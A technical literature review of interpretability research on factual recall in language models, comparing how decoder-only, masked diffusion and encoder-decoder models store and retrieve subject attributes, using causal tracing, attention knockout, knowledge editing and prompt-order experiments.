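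Another test in GPT-2 XL limited which of the subject's tokens the last position could attend to. When it could attend to the last subject token but no other part of the name, the model usually still made the same prediction. When it could attend to an earlier part of the name but not the last token, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. This is good evidence that the last subject token is the right place to measure.

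The 60% figure is probably too high, because many of the prompts begin with the subject, and GPT-style models rely heavily on the first position regardless of which word is there. When Geva and colleagues left the first position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%. Knockout can also understate a state's importance, because other positions may have copied its information in layers below the blocked ones.

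### Subject enrichment and the three-step account

Geva and colleagues measured what the subject state contains using what they called the attributes rate. They projected the state onto the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-ranked tokens, and calculated the share that appeared on a list of words associated with the subject. They compiled each list from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject, after removing common words and short fragments. The lists averaged about 1,100 tokens.

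At the last subject token, the attributes rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. Geva and colleagues call this build-up subject enrichment, and it depended mainly on the early MLPs. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero reduced the rate in GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs instead reduced it by less than 30%.

They then proposed that recall has three steps. First, the model enriches the subject state. Next, information about the relation moves to the last position. Finally, the last position attends to the subject and extracts the attribute the relation specifies. To test the last step, they checked whether the top-ranked token in any attention sublayer's output at the last position matched the model's answer.

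| Result from Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attributes rate among the initial vectors of the name's tokens | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| Peak attributes rate at the last subject token | Nearly 50% | Nearly 50% |
| Prompts where an attention output matched the answer | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The same, with attention to the subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Prompts where an MLP output matched the answer | 31.3% | 41% |

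The attributes rate is a rough measure because words that appear near a subject in Wikipedia are not always attributes of it, and a state that encoded only "ice hockey" might score well for any hockey player. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2 XL's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Scoring each subject against the list for another subject of the same kind would be a useful control.

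A high attributes rate also doesn't mean that the answer itself ranks near the top. In the cases where attention extracted the answer, its average rank in the projected subject state was about 1,000, far outside the top 50. A few very low-ranked answers could account for much of that average, but the attributes rate still can't be used to count the facts in a state.

A different experiment gives better evidence that the build-up matters. Geva and colleagues made the upper attention layers read the subject's states from an early layer instead of the current layer. This reduced the extraction rate by up to half, while doing the same at other positions had a weaker effect. The early states also contain the subject's name, so the upper layers must rely on processing at the subject positions in the layers between.

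### Attributes that nobody asked for

Suppose a prompt is a question about where Marie Curie was born, and the experimenter finds her employer and spouse, as well as "Warsaw", in the state at "Curie". The model has then looked up facts that aren't needed to answer the question. These extra facts are the key evidence of precomputation, even in a bidirectional model, because their presence can't be explained by the current question.

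In a decoder-only model, a question that comes after the subject can't affect the model's state at the subject, so the remaining uncertainty is whether that state holds the subject's attributes or only its identity. Finding attributes that the prompt doesn't ask for would also help settle this, provided the method used to read them doesn't itself derive them from the subject's identity.

Google DeepMind's study of athletes comes close to meeting this condition. In Pythia 2.8B, a decoder-only model, the researchers found an attention head in layer 16 that moved information about the sport from the athlete's name to the last position. They built a probe directly from the head's weights and the model's output vectors for the three sports. Without any training, the probe identified the sport with 98% accuracy.

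When the researchers applied the probe to earlier layers, its accuracy reached about 90% by layer 6. The prompts had begun with an example about golf, which might have cued the model to look up sports, so the researchers also gave it only a start-of-text marker and the athlete's name. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the model had looked up the sport without any question before or after the name.

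The model probably uses this information, because the probe performs the same calculation as a head that contributes to the answer. The team also trained an ordinary probe and replaced only the part of the state that it read, which changed the model's output. This is some of the strongest evidence for precomputation in a decoder, but it covers only one attribute with three possible values.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that a subject's attributes can affect the output even when they are irrelevant to the prompt. They worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B and measured how much each attention head directly raised or lowered the score of each possible next token. Some heads, which they call subject heads, attended mostly to the subject and extracted the same attributes regardless of the relation in the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one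 such head still raised the score of "basketball".

They propose that the model reaches its answer largely by addition. Subject heads raise the scores of various facts about Jordan, while relation heads raise the scores of many countries, whoever the subject is. Suppose the subject adds 2 to the scores of "basketball", "NBA" and "USA", and the relation adds 2 to those of "USA", "France" and "China". "USA" then scores 4 and the others score 2. After the softmax, "USA" is about seven times as likely as each of the others, although neither contribution alone singles it out.

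This changes the third step of Geva and colleagues' account, in which the relation determines what the model extracts. Chughtai and colleagues also found mixed heads, which attend to both subject and relation and favour the correct attribute, so the model probably does some selective extraction too. Relation heads might explain why attention still produced the answer in about 30% of Geva and colleagues' prompts when it could not reach the subject. The additive account is based on a small, handwritten dataset, and the method measures only each head's direct effect on the output.

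It is fairly clear that decoders look up some attributes of a subject before they need them. The earlier work does not show that early MLPs look up all known facts about a subject, as Chughtai and colleagues say it does. Meng and colleagues traced one requested fact per prompt, and the attributes rate counts related words. None of these studies measured what fraction of the facts a model knows about a person is present in the state at that person's name.

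### Attempts to explain the early lookup

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), the series that includes the athlete study, investigates how Pythia's MLPs look up an athlete's sport from the name. Attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the parts of the name at its last token, and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 do most of the lookup. When the researchers replaced attention outputs from layer 2 onward with their averages, the probe's accuracy was still 85% at layer 6 and reached 94% with more layers.

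The researchers could not explain what happens inside those MLPs. Their experiments ruled out the simplest hypothesis, that individual neurons detect a combination such as "Michael" and "Jordan" and directly output everything the model knows about that person. The lookup was spread over several layers, and they could not trace it to particular neurons. Their best guess was that earlier layers turn each name into a distinctive code that later layers use to look up facts, but they considered this only a partial explanation and false in its strongest form.

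Nanda and colleagues concluded that it is more useful to treat the early layers as producing an embedding of the whole name, from which later layers can read attributes, than to keep looking for structure in the lookup. Nanda later called the results fairly negative, though he still counted the analysis of the overall circuit among the studies of factual recall he trusted most. The failure to explain the lookup is not a serious problem for measuring precomputation, because an experimenter can establish that a sport is present at the name, and that the model uses it, without knowing how the MLPs retrieved it.

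### Differences between decoder families

Most of this work used GPT-style models or Pythia. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurements on 17 decoders from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that the models predicted correctly. The last subject token was important in all four families, but the sublayers that mattered differed. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early MLP outputs had the largest effect. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on it, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect.

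Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models recall facts more through early attention than through MLPs, but their results are mixed. When they repeated Meng and colleagues' severing experiment on the layers where the effect was most concentrated, severing MLPs reduced the indirect effect by about 70% to 89% in all four models. Severing attention reduced it by 31% in GPT-2 XL, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen. They argue that severing underestimates attention's role because information can take other routes.

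Choe and colleagues therefore also set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and scored the resulting tokens with a version of the attributes rate that accepts near-synonyms. In the Qwen-based models, removing early attention caused a large drop. They take this as confirmation, but early attention also combines the tokens of a name, and a model that can't identify the subject can't look up its attributes. The results support the view that Qwen models depend on early attention at the subject, but don't show that attention, rather than the MLPs, stores the facts.

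To check whether long names were responsible, Choe and colleagues built a set of 100 prompts in which every subject was a single token. The difference between the families remained, which makes the name-gathering explanation less likely. But in all the models tested, more of the effect moved to the token right after the subject. Choe and colleagues suggest that a one-token name gives the model too few positions to accumulate information.

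An experiment that reads only the last subject token may underestimate how much a decoder precomputes about subjects with short names. Reading the next token as well would help, but that token is the first word of the relation. One solution is to use prompts whose relations start with the same word. "Marie Curie was born in" and "Marie Curie was married to" differ only after "was", so the decoder's states are identical in both prompts through "was".

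Choe and colleagues could not attribute the family differences to MLP width, the number of attention heads, the type of attention or vocabulary size. There were also exceptions within families, including Llama 3.2 3B, where removing early attention caused a clear drop. Dream, a bidirectional model, is derived from Qwen2.5, so if its early attention matters more than Llama 3's, the difference may come from Qwen2.5 rather than from Dream's attention mask.

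## Repeating the measurement in bidirectional models

Causal tracing is easier to interpret in a decoder than in a bidirectional model. If restoring a decoder's state at "Curie" brings back "Warsaw", that state cannot contain the question, because "was born in" comes later. In a bidirectional model, the same result has at least three explanations. At the name, the model may have looked up many facts about Curie, looked up only her birthplace, or combined the name with the question and then looked up her birthplace at another position.

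### Adapting causal tracing to masked models

A decoder gives its answer at the last token of the prompt, but a masked diffusion model gives it at a masked position, so the experimenter has to add mask tokens after the prompt and read the probability of the correct object there. Park and Jo added eight mask tokens and read the answer at the first, using only facts with one-token answers. The name's tokens can attend to the masks, so adding more masks may change the subject state. Park and Jo chose eight to resemble the input the model has when it generates text. They also traced a single pass through the model, since filling in masks over several steps would mix the effects of different steps.

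Dream predicts each token from the previous position, so the state at the last word of the prompt produces the answer. An experimenter who overlooks this could mistake the position where Dream outputs its answer for one where it processes the relation.

The other choice is how to corrupt the subject. Park and Jo kept the usual random noise and left the mask tokens untouched. Guo and colleagues, in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, replaced the subject with mask tokens. Their clean run masks only the object, and their corrupted run masks the subject as well.

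Mask tokens have the advantage of being common in training, whereas noisy vectors are unlike any input the model was trained on. But a mask token also marks a gap to fill, which may change how that position attends to the rest of the text. Ordinary decoders have no mask token, so comparing the two kinds of model requires a form of corruption that works in both, such as noise or another person's name.

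Both methods corrupt the subject and leave the relation intact. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) describes the opposite procedure, tested on GPT-2 XL, which adds noise to the relation tokens. This would be a useful control in masked models. If the subject comes before the relation, restoring the subject's state in a decoder cannot change the output, because the noise never reached that state. In a masked model, restoring it might recover some of the answer, which would show that the state contained information about the relation, or even the answer itself. Neither Park and Jo nor Guo and colleagues report this test.

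### The same site, with a weaker peak

Park and Jo's two main pairs of models were Llama 3 8B with LLaDA, and Qwen2.5 7B with Dream. They traced all four models on 1,209 facts from Meng and colleagues, keeping only the facts that each model predicted correctly.

Every model had an early site at the last subject token in the early to middle layers, which came mainly from the MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, where attention mattered more. For LLaDA and Dream, Park and Jo checked the early site in two other ways. They estimated each MLP output's contribution from how much small changes to it affected the answer, and set the MLP outputs in ten adjacent layers to zero. Both methods ranked the layers in nearly the same order as tracing did, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98.

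Three further pairs gave similar results: Llama 3 with LLaDA 1.5, Llama 2 7B with DiffuLLaMA, and GPT-2-medium with DiffuGPT. The only exception was DiffuGPT, where the effect peaked at the first subject token instead of the last. These pairs add less evidence than their number suggests, because LLaDA 1.5 is LLaDA with further alignment training, and DiffuLLaMA and DiffuGPT, like Dream, started from the weights of decoders. Only the LLaDA results show that a masked model can develop this site without inheriting it.

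Qwen2.5 and Dream also had a smaller early effect from attention. This fits the finding of Choe and colleagues that early attention matters more in Qwen models, and suggests that Dream inherited the effect. An early attention effect is not by itself evidence that the relation has reached the name. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a strong one at the last subject token in GPT-J, a decoder, where the relation cannot reach the name if it comes later. The paper suggests that attention was assembling the pieces of the name.

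The early site was much weaker in the masked models. Tracing tends to give sharper peaks for facts a model is confident about, so Park and Jo grouped the facts by the probability of the correct answer in the clean run and compared the models within each group. The table shows four of their nine groups. Each value is the highest average share of the lost probability recovered at the last subject token.

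| Clean probability of the answer | Llama 3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78% | 14% | 77% | 35% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 68% | 20% | 74% | 46% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

The masked model had the lower peak in all nine groups. LLaDA's peak was between 18% and 57% of Llama 3's, and Dream's was between 41% and 72% of Qwen2.5's. Differences in confidence therefore do not explain the gap. Differences in the facts tested might explain some of it, because each model was given the facts it knew. The nine groups contain 835 facts for Llama 3 and 548 for LLaDA.

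Park and Jo conclude that recall in masked models is spread across more layers and positions. That seems likely, but it may not mean that these models retrieve facts differently. In a decoder, only the last token of "Marie Curie" can attend to the whole name, while in a bidirectional model both tokens can, and the answer position may use both. Restoring one of them would recover less of the answer, even if the model looked up the same attributes as a decoder. Restoring all the subject tokens together in both kinds of model would test this explanation.

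### Editing at different positions

Park and Jo also tested where an edit works best. They used MEMIT, which changes many facts at once by adjusting the MLP weights in several adjacent layers. To apply it to a masked model, they put one mask token in the answer slot for each token of the new object. They kept these masks when reading the state at the name, because the masks can affect that state.

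In LLaDA and Dream, edits worked best at the last subject token, still worked well at the first, and worked much less well after the subject. Park and Jo report similar trends in the decoders. These are the shares of edits that made each of the three additional masked models produce the new object:

| Edited position | LLaDA 1.5 | DiffuLLaMA | DiffuGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subject token | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
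| Last subject token | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| First token after the subject | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Answer mask | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

DiffuGPT was easiest to edit at the last subject token, although tracing had pointed to the first. In Dream, edits worked across a much broader range of layers than tracing picked out, and the rank correlation between editing and tracing results was only 0.33, compared with 0.98 in LLaDA. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a model normally looks up a fact, as Hase and colleagues also found in decoders.

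As answers got longer, the success rate of edits fell much more in the bidirectional models than in the autoregressive ones. Park and Jo edited 200 facts at each answer length from one to four tokens. From one token to four, the success rate fell from 0.98 to 0.89 in Llama 3 and from 0.92 to 0.27 in LLaDA. It stayed at 0.95 or above in Qwen2.5 but fell from 0.97 to 0.34 in Dream.

The problem in the masked models was that Park and Jo had fitted each edit with the whole answer masked, but the model fills in the answer step by step. They took edits after which LLaDA correctly predicted every token of the new answer, then revealed the first token. In 33.1% to 53.4% of cases, depending on the length of the answer, LLaDA then got at least one of the remaining tokens wrong. When they also fitted the edits on partly filled answers, the success rate for four-token answers rose to 0.73 in LLaDA and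 0.80 in Dream.

This matters for comparing stored and recomputed states, because LLaDA's state at the name can change with each new token of the answer. The failures could arise from changes in that state or at the answer positions. Park and Jo did not separate these possibilities.

### Whether the relation reaches the name

Guo and colleagues argue that a masked model does not look up a fact from the subject alone. On their account, attention in the first layer, which they call layer 0, brings the wording of the relation to the name. The MLPs in the next few layers then use the combined state to look up the answer. They call this combined state the factual access state and describe it as a function of three things:

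state = f(visible entity, wording of the relation, direction of the question)

A question is forward if it gives the subject and asks for the object, and reverse if it gives the object and asks for the subject. If this account is right, the state at "Curie" differs between "was born in" and "was married to", and even between two ways of asking where she was born.

Their first evidence comes from tracing LLaDA on CounterFact. They restored different parts of the early layers at all the subject tokens and measured the indirect effect.

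| Part restored at the subject tokens | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 0.936 |
| Layer-0 attention only | 0.238 |
| Layer-0 MLP only | −0.015 |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 only | 0.781 |
| Layer-0 attention and MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |

The figure of 0.936 is less informative than it looks, because we would expect a value close to 1 in nearly any model. Restoring every subject token from the first layer onward almost undoes the corruption, since the other positions receive information from the masked name only in that first layer. The figure is consistent with LLaDA spreading information about the subject over the whole name, since Park and Jo recovered at most 49% of the lost probability on average by restoring the last subject token alone. But the two studies corrupted the input differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

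No single MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03, so the MLPs' contribution is spread over many layers, while layer-0 attention stands out as a single component. Guo and colleagues take the combined result of 0.943 to be consistent with MLPs that depend on what layer-0 attention adds. However, the restored MLP outputs came from the clean run, where layer-0 attention was intact, so restoring them can't show whether they depend on it. In another test, on 550 facts, restoring only the MLPs in layers 0 to 8 recovered 0.917, which left little for attention to add.

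Guo and colleagues tested whether a later peak, in layers 18 to 25, was a second place where the model looks up facts. When they restored the early layers but held the later subject states at their corrupted values, the effect fell from 0.946 to 0.019. When they restored the later layers and blocked the early ones, it stayed at 1.012. The later subject states therefore appear to pass on information the model already has. In a test on 194 facts, the name stayed important until about layer 24 of 32, and the answer mask took over between layers 25 and 28.

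Guo and colleagues limited which positions the subject tokens could attend to in layer 0 to find out what attention in that layer contributes. The attention sinks mentioned in the table are positions that receive a lot of attention regardless of what they contain.

| Attention kept at the subject tokens | Indirect effect and standard error | Share of 0.238 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the attention sink | 0.187 ± 0.047 | 79% |
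| Relation only | 0.199 ± 0.044 | 84% |
| Other subject tokens only | 0.049 ± 0.035 | 21% |
| The same token only | 0.008 ± 0.010 | 3% |
| Mask tokens only | −0.008 ± 0.010 | 0% |

The 84% is a rough estimate. Two standard errors on either side of 0.199 give a range of 0.111 to 0.287, or 47% to 121% of the full effect, and this ignores any uncertainty in the 0.238. Guo and colleagues do not state how many facts they used for this test. The ranking is more certain, because the relation's effect exceeds that of the other subject tokens by 0.150, about 2.7 standard errors if the two estimates are independent.

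A more serious problem is that the relation is visible in both the clean and the corrupted run, so the first-layer value vectors at "was born in" are identical in both. In that layer, the input from those words to the name's position can differ only in the attention weights, which depend on whether the name or a mask token is present. The indirect effect of 0.199 shows that this difference matters, but it doesn't measure how much information about the relation the subject state contains.

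### Removing the relation from the subject state

Guo and colleagues provide better evidence in an experiment on document retrieval. They wrote four short cards about each film, each giving one fact, such as the film's director or composer. They gave Dream a question about one of these facts, took the state at the film's name after the first layer, and looked for the card whose state at the film's name was most similar.

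Among the four cards for the right film, this method picked the one with the right relation 54.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Guo and colleagues then subtracted what first-layer attention had carried from the relation words to the name. Accuracy on the relation fell to 27.1%, although the method still identified the right film every time. When they instead subtracted equally large contributions that came from other words, accuracy on the relation was 54.4%.

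When they also replaced the relation's contribution with that of a different relation, the method chose the card for the substituted relation 56.4% of the time, up from 14.9%. This is strong evidence that Dream's subject state contains information about the relation from the first layer onward. Removing the contribution also reduced accuracy from 41.8% to 30.2% when they read the input to the MLP's output weights in the next layer. The information therefore reaches at least one of the MLPs that might look up facts.

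The information is sometimes about the wrong relation. Some questions named two films and then asked for "the director of the former and the composer of the latter". After the first layer, the state at each film's name matched the other film's relation 48.0% of the time and the correct one 42.5%. Early attention seems to bring in nearby relation words without always matching them to the right film. Later layers may correct this, since retrieval on such questions improved when Guo and colleagues used states from deeper in the network.

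These experiments show that Dream's subject state is sensitive to the question. They do not show that Dream uses the relation at the name when it recalls a fact, because the model did not have to answer.

### Dream and the reversed roles

Guo and colleagues repeated their basic tracing on Dream with 432 facts. Again, the subject tokens mattered most in the early layers, with an attention effect of about 0.25 in layers 0 to 5, and the answer mask mattered most near the end. They describe Dream as independently trained, but its weights came from Qwen2.5, which also has an early attention effect at the subject. The tracing on Dream therefore can't show that this attention carries the relation, and the retrieval experiment is better evidence for that.

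Dream also had an attention effect of about 0.20 at the relation words in layers 18 to 23. Guo and colleagues link this to information moving from the name to the answer mask. Another possible explanation is that Dream predicts each token from the previous position, and the last word of the relation comes just before the answer. But that would not explain why the answer mask also became important in the last few layers.

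They then swapped the roles of subject and object in LLaDA. For 156 facts, they masked the subject and had the model predict it with the object visible. The object now behaved as the subject had. Its hidden states had an effect above 0.9 in the early layers, the effect of its MLPs peaked at about 0.9 in layers 0 to 8, and its layer-0 attention had an effect of about 0.45.

So the early site is at whichever entity the model can see. This is consistent with the model starting its lookup from the visible entity, and it is evidence against the idea that LLaDA can retrieve facts only from the subject. The swap provides little evidence about whether the visible entity's state includes the relation, because it would also occur in a model that used the entity alone.

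### Paraphrases and reversed questions

If someone edits a model to say that Marie Curie was born in Lyon, and the model starts its lookup from the visible entity, the edit may fail on the reversed question, "Who was born in Lyon?" Decoders have a related weakness called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to answer the corresponding question about B. Guo and colleagues report that recent analyses have found that bidirectional attention does not eliminate such failures.

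They tested reversed questions on BAKE, a set of edits designed for this purpose. An answer counted as correct if the model preferred the subject in the edit to the original one. The basic version of their method changes only the forward fact. Another version adds a reverse edit, starting from the object. The full version fits both edits on inputs with parts of the relation masked.

| Edit | LLaDA, reversed questions | Dream, reversed questions |
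|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Forward and reverse | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Forward and reverse, with parts of the relation masked | 63.2% | 83.6% |

The forward edit had almost no effect on reversed questions. Guo and colleagues explain this by comparing lookup keys. In this context, a key is the vector k that enters the MLP's output weights at the visible entity. They calculate how strongly a question triggers an edit as

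α(k) = (aᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (aᵀ C⁻¹ a)

where a is the average key to which they fitted the edit, and C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. The value is 1 for the key a itself and near 0 for an unrelated one. In LLaDA, a forward edit had an average α of 0.61 on paraphrases of the original question but only 0.08 on reversed questions. Adding a reverse edit raised the latter to 0.56.

These results are good evidence that the model uses different keys for forward and reversed questions, but weak evidence that a key contains the relation. A reversed question contains "Lyon" instead of "Marie Curie", so the keys would differ even if the model made each one from the entity alone.

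Paraphrases are a better test because the subject stays the same. If the key were made from the subject alone, changing the wording after the name should not change the key. The α of 0.61 for paraphrases suggests that wording matters, although some of the difference could come from words before the name. The subject also matters a great deal, since questions about other subjects, from a different dataset, had an average α of only 0.03. The most useful comparison would be between two relations for the same subject, such as Curie's birthplace and her spouse, but Guo and colleagues do not report one.

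Editing success is harder to interpret, because it can rise when the edit writes a better output (its value) as well as when it covers more of the keys that paraphrases produce. On CounterFact, fitting edits with parts of the relation masked raised success on paraphrases from 53.7% to 67.9% in LLaDA and from 72.1% to 99.2% in Dream. Most of LLaDA's gain remained when the number of training inputs was held constant. In the BAKE tests on LLaDA, α on paraphrases barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.62, while the effect of the edit on the answer more than doubled. Guo and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to a better value and only a little to a better match between keys.

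If a masked model's key contains the relation, changing one fact about a person should damage other facts about that person less than it does in a decoder. Park and Jo measured this using relation specificity, a metric in RippleEdits. Before their correction for longer answers, Llama 3 and LLaDA both scored 0.65, while Qwen2.5 scored 0.41 and Dream 0.56. But they scored only successful edits, which were 18% to 20% of edits in the masked models and 44% to 99% in the decoders, so the comparison is inconclusive.

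### How far the two studies agree

Both studies find that early MLPs at the subject are important for recall in LLaDA and Dream. Guo and colleagues accept the location Park and Jo identify and ask what the model uses there, so the studies are compatible. But Park and Jo's finding that decoders and masked models share this location does not show that they do the same thing there. For example, a restored state at "Curie" could carry information about the question in LLaDA but not in Llama 3.

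Park and Jo report a secondary early attention effect in Qwen2.5 and Dream but not in LLaDA, whereas Guo and colleagues find that layer-0 attention is the most important single component in LLaDA. Their methods differ enough to explain this tension. Park and Jo added noise, then restored attention at one position at a time in a window of ten layers. Guo and colleagues replaced the name with masks, then restored a single layer at all the subject tokens. Testing layer-0 attention on the same facts with both kinds of corruption would show whether the effect depends on using masks.

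Only Park and Jo measured decoders. Guo and colleagues take their account of recall in decoders from both Geva and colleagues and Meng and colleagues. The causal mask guarantees that a decoder's subject state cannot contain information about a relation that comes later in the text, so Guo and colleagues did not need an experiment to show this. But they did not trace a decoder to measure its layer-0 attention effect, which the GPT-J result suggests could be substantial.

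Guo and colleagues also took their editing figures for decoders from earlier publications, in which ROME succeeded on about 98% of paraphrases in both GPT-J and Llama 2. Their own basic edits in LLaDA succeeded on 53.7%. We would expect this gap if wording affects the subject state only in the masked model, but the models and editing setups also differed, and Guo and colleagues say that the published results are not controlled comparisons.

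### Encoder-decoder and BERT-type models

A similar site appears in mT5, a multilingual encoder-decoder model. Its encoder reads the input with bidirectional attention, and its decoder generates the answer from left to right, drawing on the encoder's output through cross-attention. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) compared a 3.7-billion-parameter version of mT5 with two multilingual decoders, XGLM and EuroLLM. They added noise to the subject and tested each model only on facts it recalled correctly, including 1,543 in English for mT5.

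In mT5, MLPs at the last subject token had a strong effect throughout the encoder's 24 layers. The effect at the first subject token was only slightly weaker, which again fits the idea that bidirectional models can hold information about the whole name at several of its tokens. EuroLLM had an early MLP site like those in other decoders, but XGLM had none, so not all decoders share this pattern.

Fierro and colleagues also repeated Geva and colleagues' check of which sublayer outputs match the answer, this time at the decoder's last position. In mT5, the matches came mostly from cross-attention and peaked in decoder layers 19 and 22. The encoder's states might therefore already contain the answer, or cross-attention might convert information about the subject into the answer while moving that information to the decoder.

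Another experiment by Fierro and colleagues comes close to testing for attributes that the question is not about. They copied the state at the last position from a model's run on one prompt, such as "The capital of France is", into the same layer of its run on another, such as "The language spoken in Germany is". If the copied state contains the request for a capital but not yet the answer, the model should output "Berlin". They saw such answers in all three models and concluded from them that mT5's last position holds the relation in layers 15 to 21.

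The mT5 encoder can therefore process "Germany" together with a question about language and still produce a state from which the decoder can name the capital. This state can support answers to questions other than the one in the prompt. But it may contain only the identity of the country, with the decoder looking up the capital. Fierro and colleagues report the number of such answers only in a graph, and they did not test how many attributes of one subject the decoder could obtain in this way.

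A brief search found no comparable causal tracing for BERT and similar encoders. Such a study would help show whether the early site depends on training a model to generate text. The encoders in the Ettin suite would be good candidates because each has a matching decoder trained on the same text.

### The missing measurement

Neither Park and Jo nor Guo and colleagues count how many attributes a bidirectional model's subject state contains beyond the one the question asks for. Without that count, we can't tell whether the model computes many facts at the subject's name, as decoders appear to do to some extent, or only the one asked for.

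This count is still needed even if there is evidence that the state contains the relation. In "Marie Curie was born in", LLaDA's state at "Curie" might contain her birthplace, employer and spouse, along with a signal that the question is about her birthplace. LLaDA would then be preparing as much as a decoder does. The state might instead contain only her birthplace, or only her name and the question. The tracing results are compatible with all three possibilities, and so are the retrieval results, because the retrieval experiment measures which relation the state matches, not which facts it contains.

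The count would use the same facts in both kinds of model. The experimenter would first check that the model can produce Curie's employer and spouse when asked, then give it the question about her birthplace and try to read both facts from the state at her name. Repeating this with the relation masked would show whether the masked model's state contains more of her attributes when the input doesn't specify which one is needed.

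## Moving the question before or after the subject

Testing the mask explanation takes only one decoder-only model and two prompts, one with the question before the subject and one with it after. At the subject, the decoder has access to the question only if the question comes first. If the mask is why its state at "Curie" holds facts not needed to answer the question, that state should hold fewer of them when the question comes first. The weights, the mask and the requested fact are the same in both prompts.

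### One fact in two orders

"Marie Curie was born in" and "The birthplace of Marie Curie is" should be completed with the same fact, but the causal mask lets the tokens of "Marie Curie" attend to the words that specify the question only in the second prompt.

| Attention link | "Marie Curie was born in" | "The birthplace of Marie Curie is" |
|---|---|---|
| From "Curie" to "born" or "birthplace" | No | Yes |
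| From "born" or "birthplace" to "Curie" | Yes | No |
| From the last word to "Curie" | Yes | Yes |
| From the last word to "born" or "birthplace" | Yes | Yes |

A bidirectional model has all four links in both prompts, so the order should matter much less to it.

Putting the relation before the subject lets a decoder use the relation when it processes the subject, but it may not do so. Text that begins "The birthplace of Marie Curie" might go on to mention her husband, and the model has only one stored state at her name to draw on. The test is therefore more informative if the irrelevant attributes disappear when the relation comes first, which would show that access to the question matters. If they remain, the mask could still be why the model learned to look them up during training. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) argues that decoders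 need fine-tuning to make full use of this kind of access.

Geva and colleagues split their factual prompts by whether the subject came first. In both groups, information about the subject reached the last position in the same range of layers. Blocking the last position's attention to the relation words hurt predictions more when the relation came first. We would expect the opposite if the model had already used the relation to select the answer at the subject. But when the relation came first, it occupied the first position, which GPT-style models rely on whatever word is there, and this may explain the larger effect. Repeating the test with a neutral token in front would remove this problem.

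### What a decoder stores when the question comes first

The most direct evidence comes from experiments with lists rather than facts about people. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a list of objects and asked it, for example, to find the fruit.

When the question came after the list, a small set of attention heads, acting at the end of the prompt, selected the matching item. Their query vectors represented the criterion, such as "is a fruit". Sen Sharma and colleagues copied these vectors into a prompt that asked for a vehicle in a different list, and the model chose the fruit in that list 86.3% of the time. When they also swapped the fruit's key vectors with those of an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item 78.3% of the time. The model had therefore precomputed each item's category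 before it had access to the question.

When the question came before the list, copying the criterion had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model was now checking each item as it read it and storing the result as a flag. To test this, they replaced every item's states with states from runs that asked other questions about the same list, choosing the runs so that only one item came from a run in which it was the right answer. They also replaced the states at the last two tokens with those from yet another question. When they replaced the last two tokens' states in the early to middle layers, the model consistently chose the item whose states came from a run in which it was right, although it answered neither the prompt's own question nor the one used for the last two tokens. When the question came after the list, replacing the items' states in this way had little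 effect.

When the question comes first, a decoder can use it while processing the item. The item's state may still contain just as many other facts, because a flag takes only about one bit and the model could add it to everything it normally looks up.

Another of their results suggests that decoders do not look up every attribute equally well by default. Copying the criterion worked 83.6% of the time when the model picked out people by profession, but only 50.4% for nationality. A prefix that prompted the model to recall the relevant information raised success by about 10 points for nationality and for the countries of landmarks. The prefix may have made the model look up these attributes at the names, but it could have helped in some other way.

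### The prompt-order study

Ok and Lee (2026) ran the largest comparison of prompt orders in *Lost in the Prompt Order*. They gave models multiple-choice questions about a passage, with the passage either first (context, question, options) or last (question, options, context). The options play the part of the subject here, because the model can process them with access to the passage only when the passage comes first.

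Ok and Lee tested 21 decoders with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families. The questions came from LogiQA (logical reasoning), SciQ (science), and the middle-school and high-school parts of RACE (reading comprehension). Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. For the decoders, they took the most probable option letter as the answer.

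| Model | Context first | Context last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 decoder-only models | 69.3% | 54.5% | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 81.9% | 65.5% | 16.4 |
| Dream 7B | 77.6% | 78.0% | −0.4 |
| Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model (four sizes) | 68.0% | 65.7% | 2.3 |
| BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (six encoders) | 21.7% | 21.7% | 0.0 |
| FalconMamba-7B | 72.2% | 54.0% | 18.2 |

Ok and Lee count the encoder-only result as evidence for the mask explanation, but these models did worse than guessing in both orders. A model that can't do the task will show no gap between the two orders, whatever its mask.

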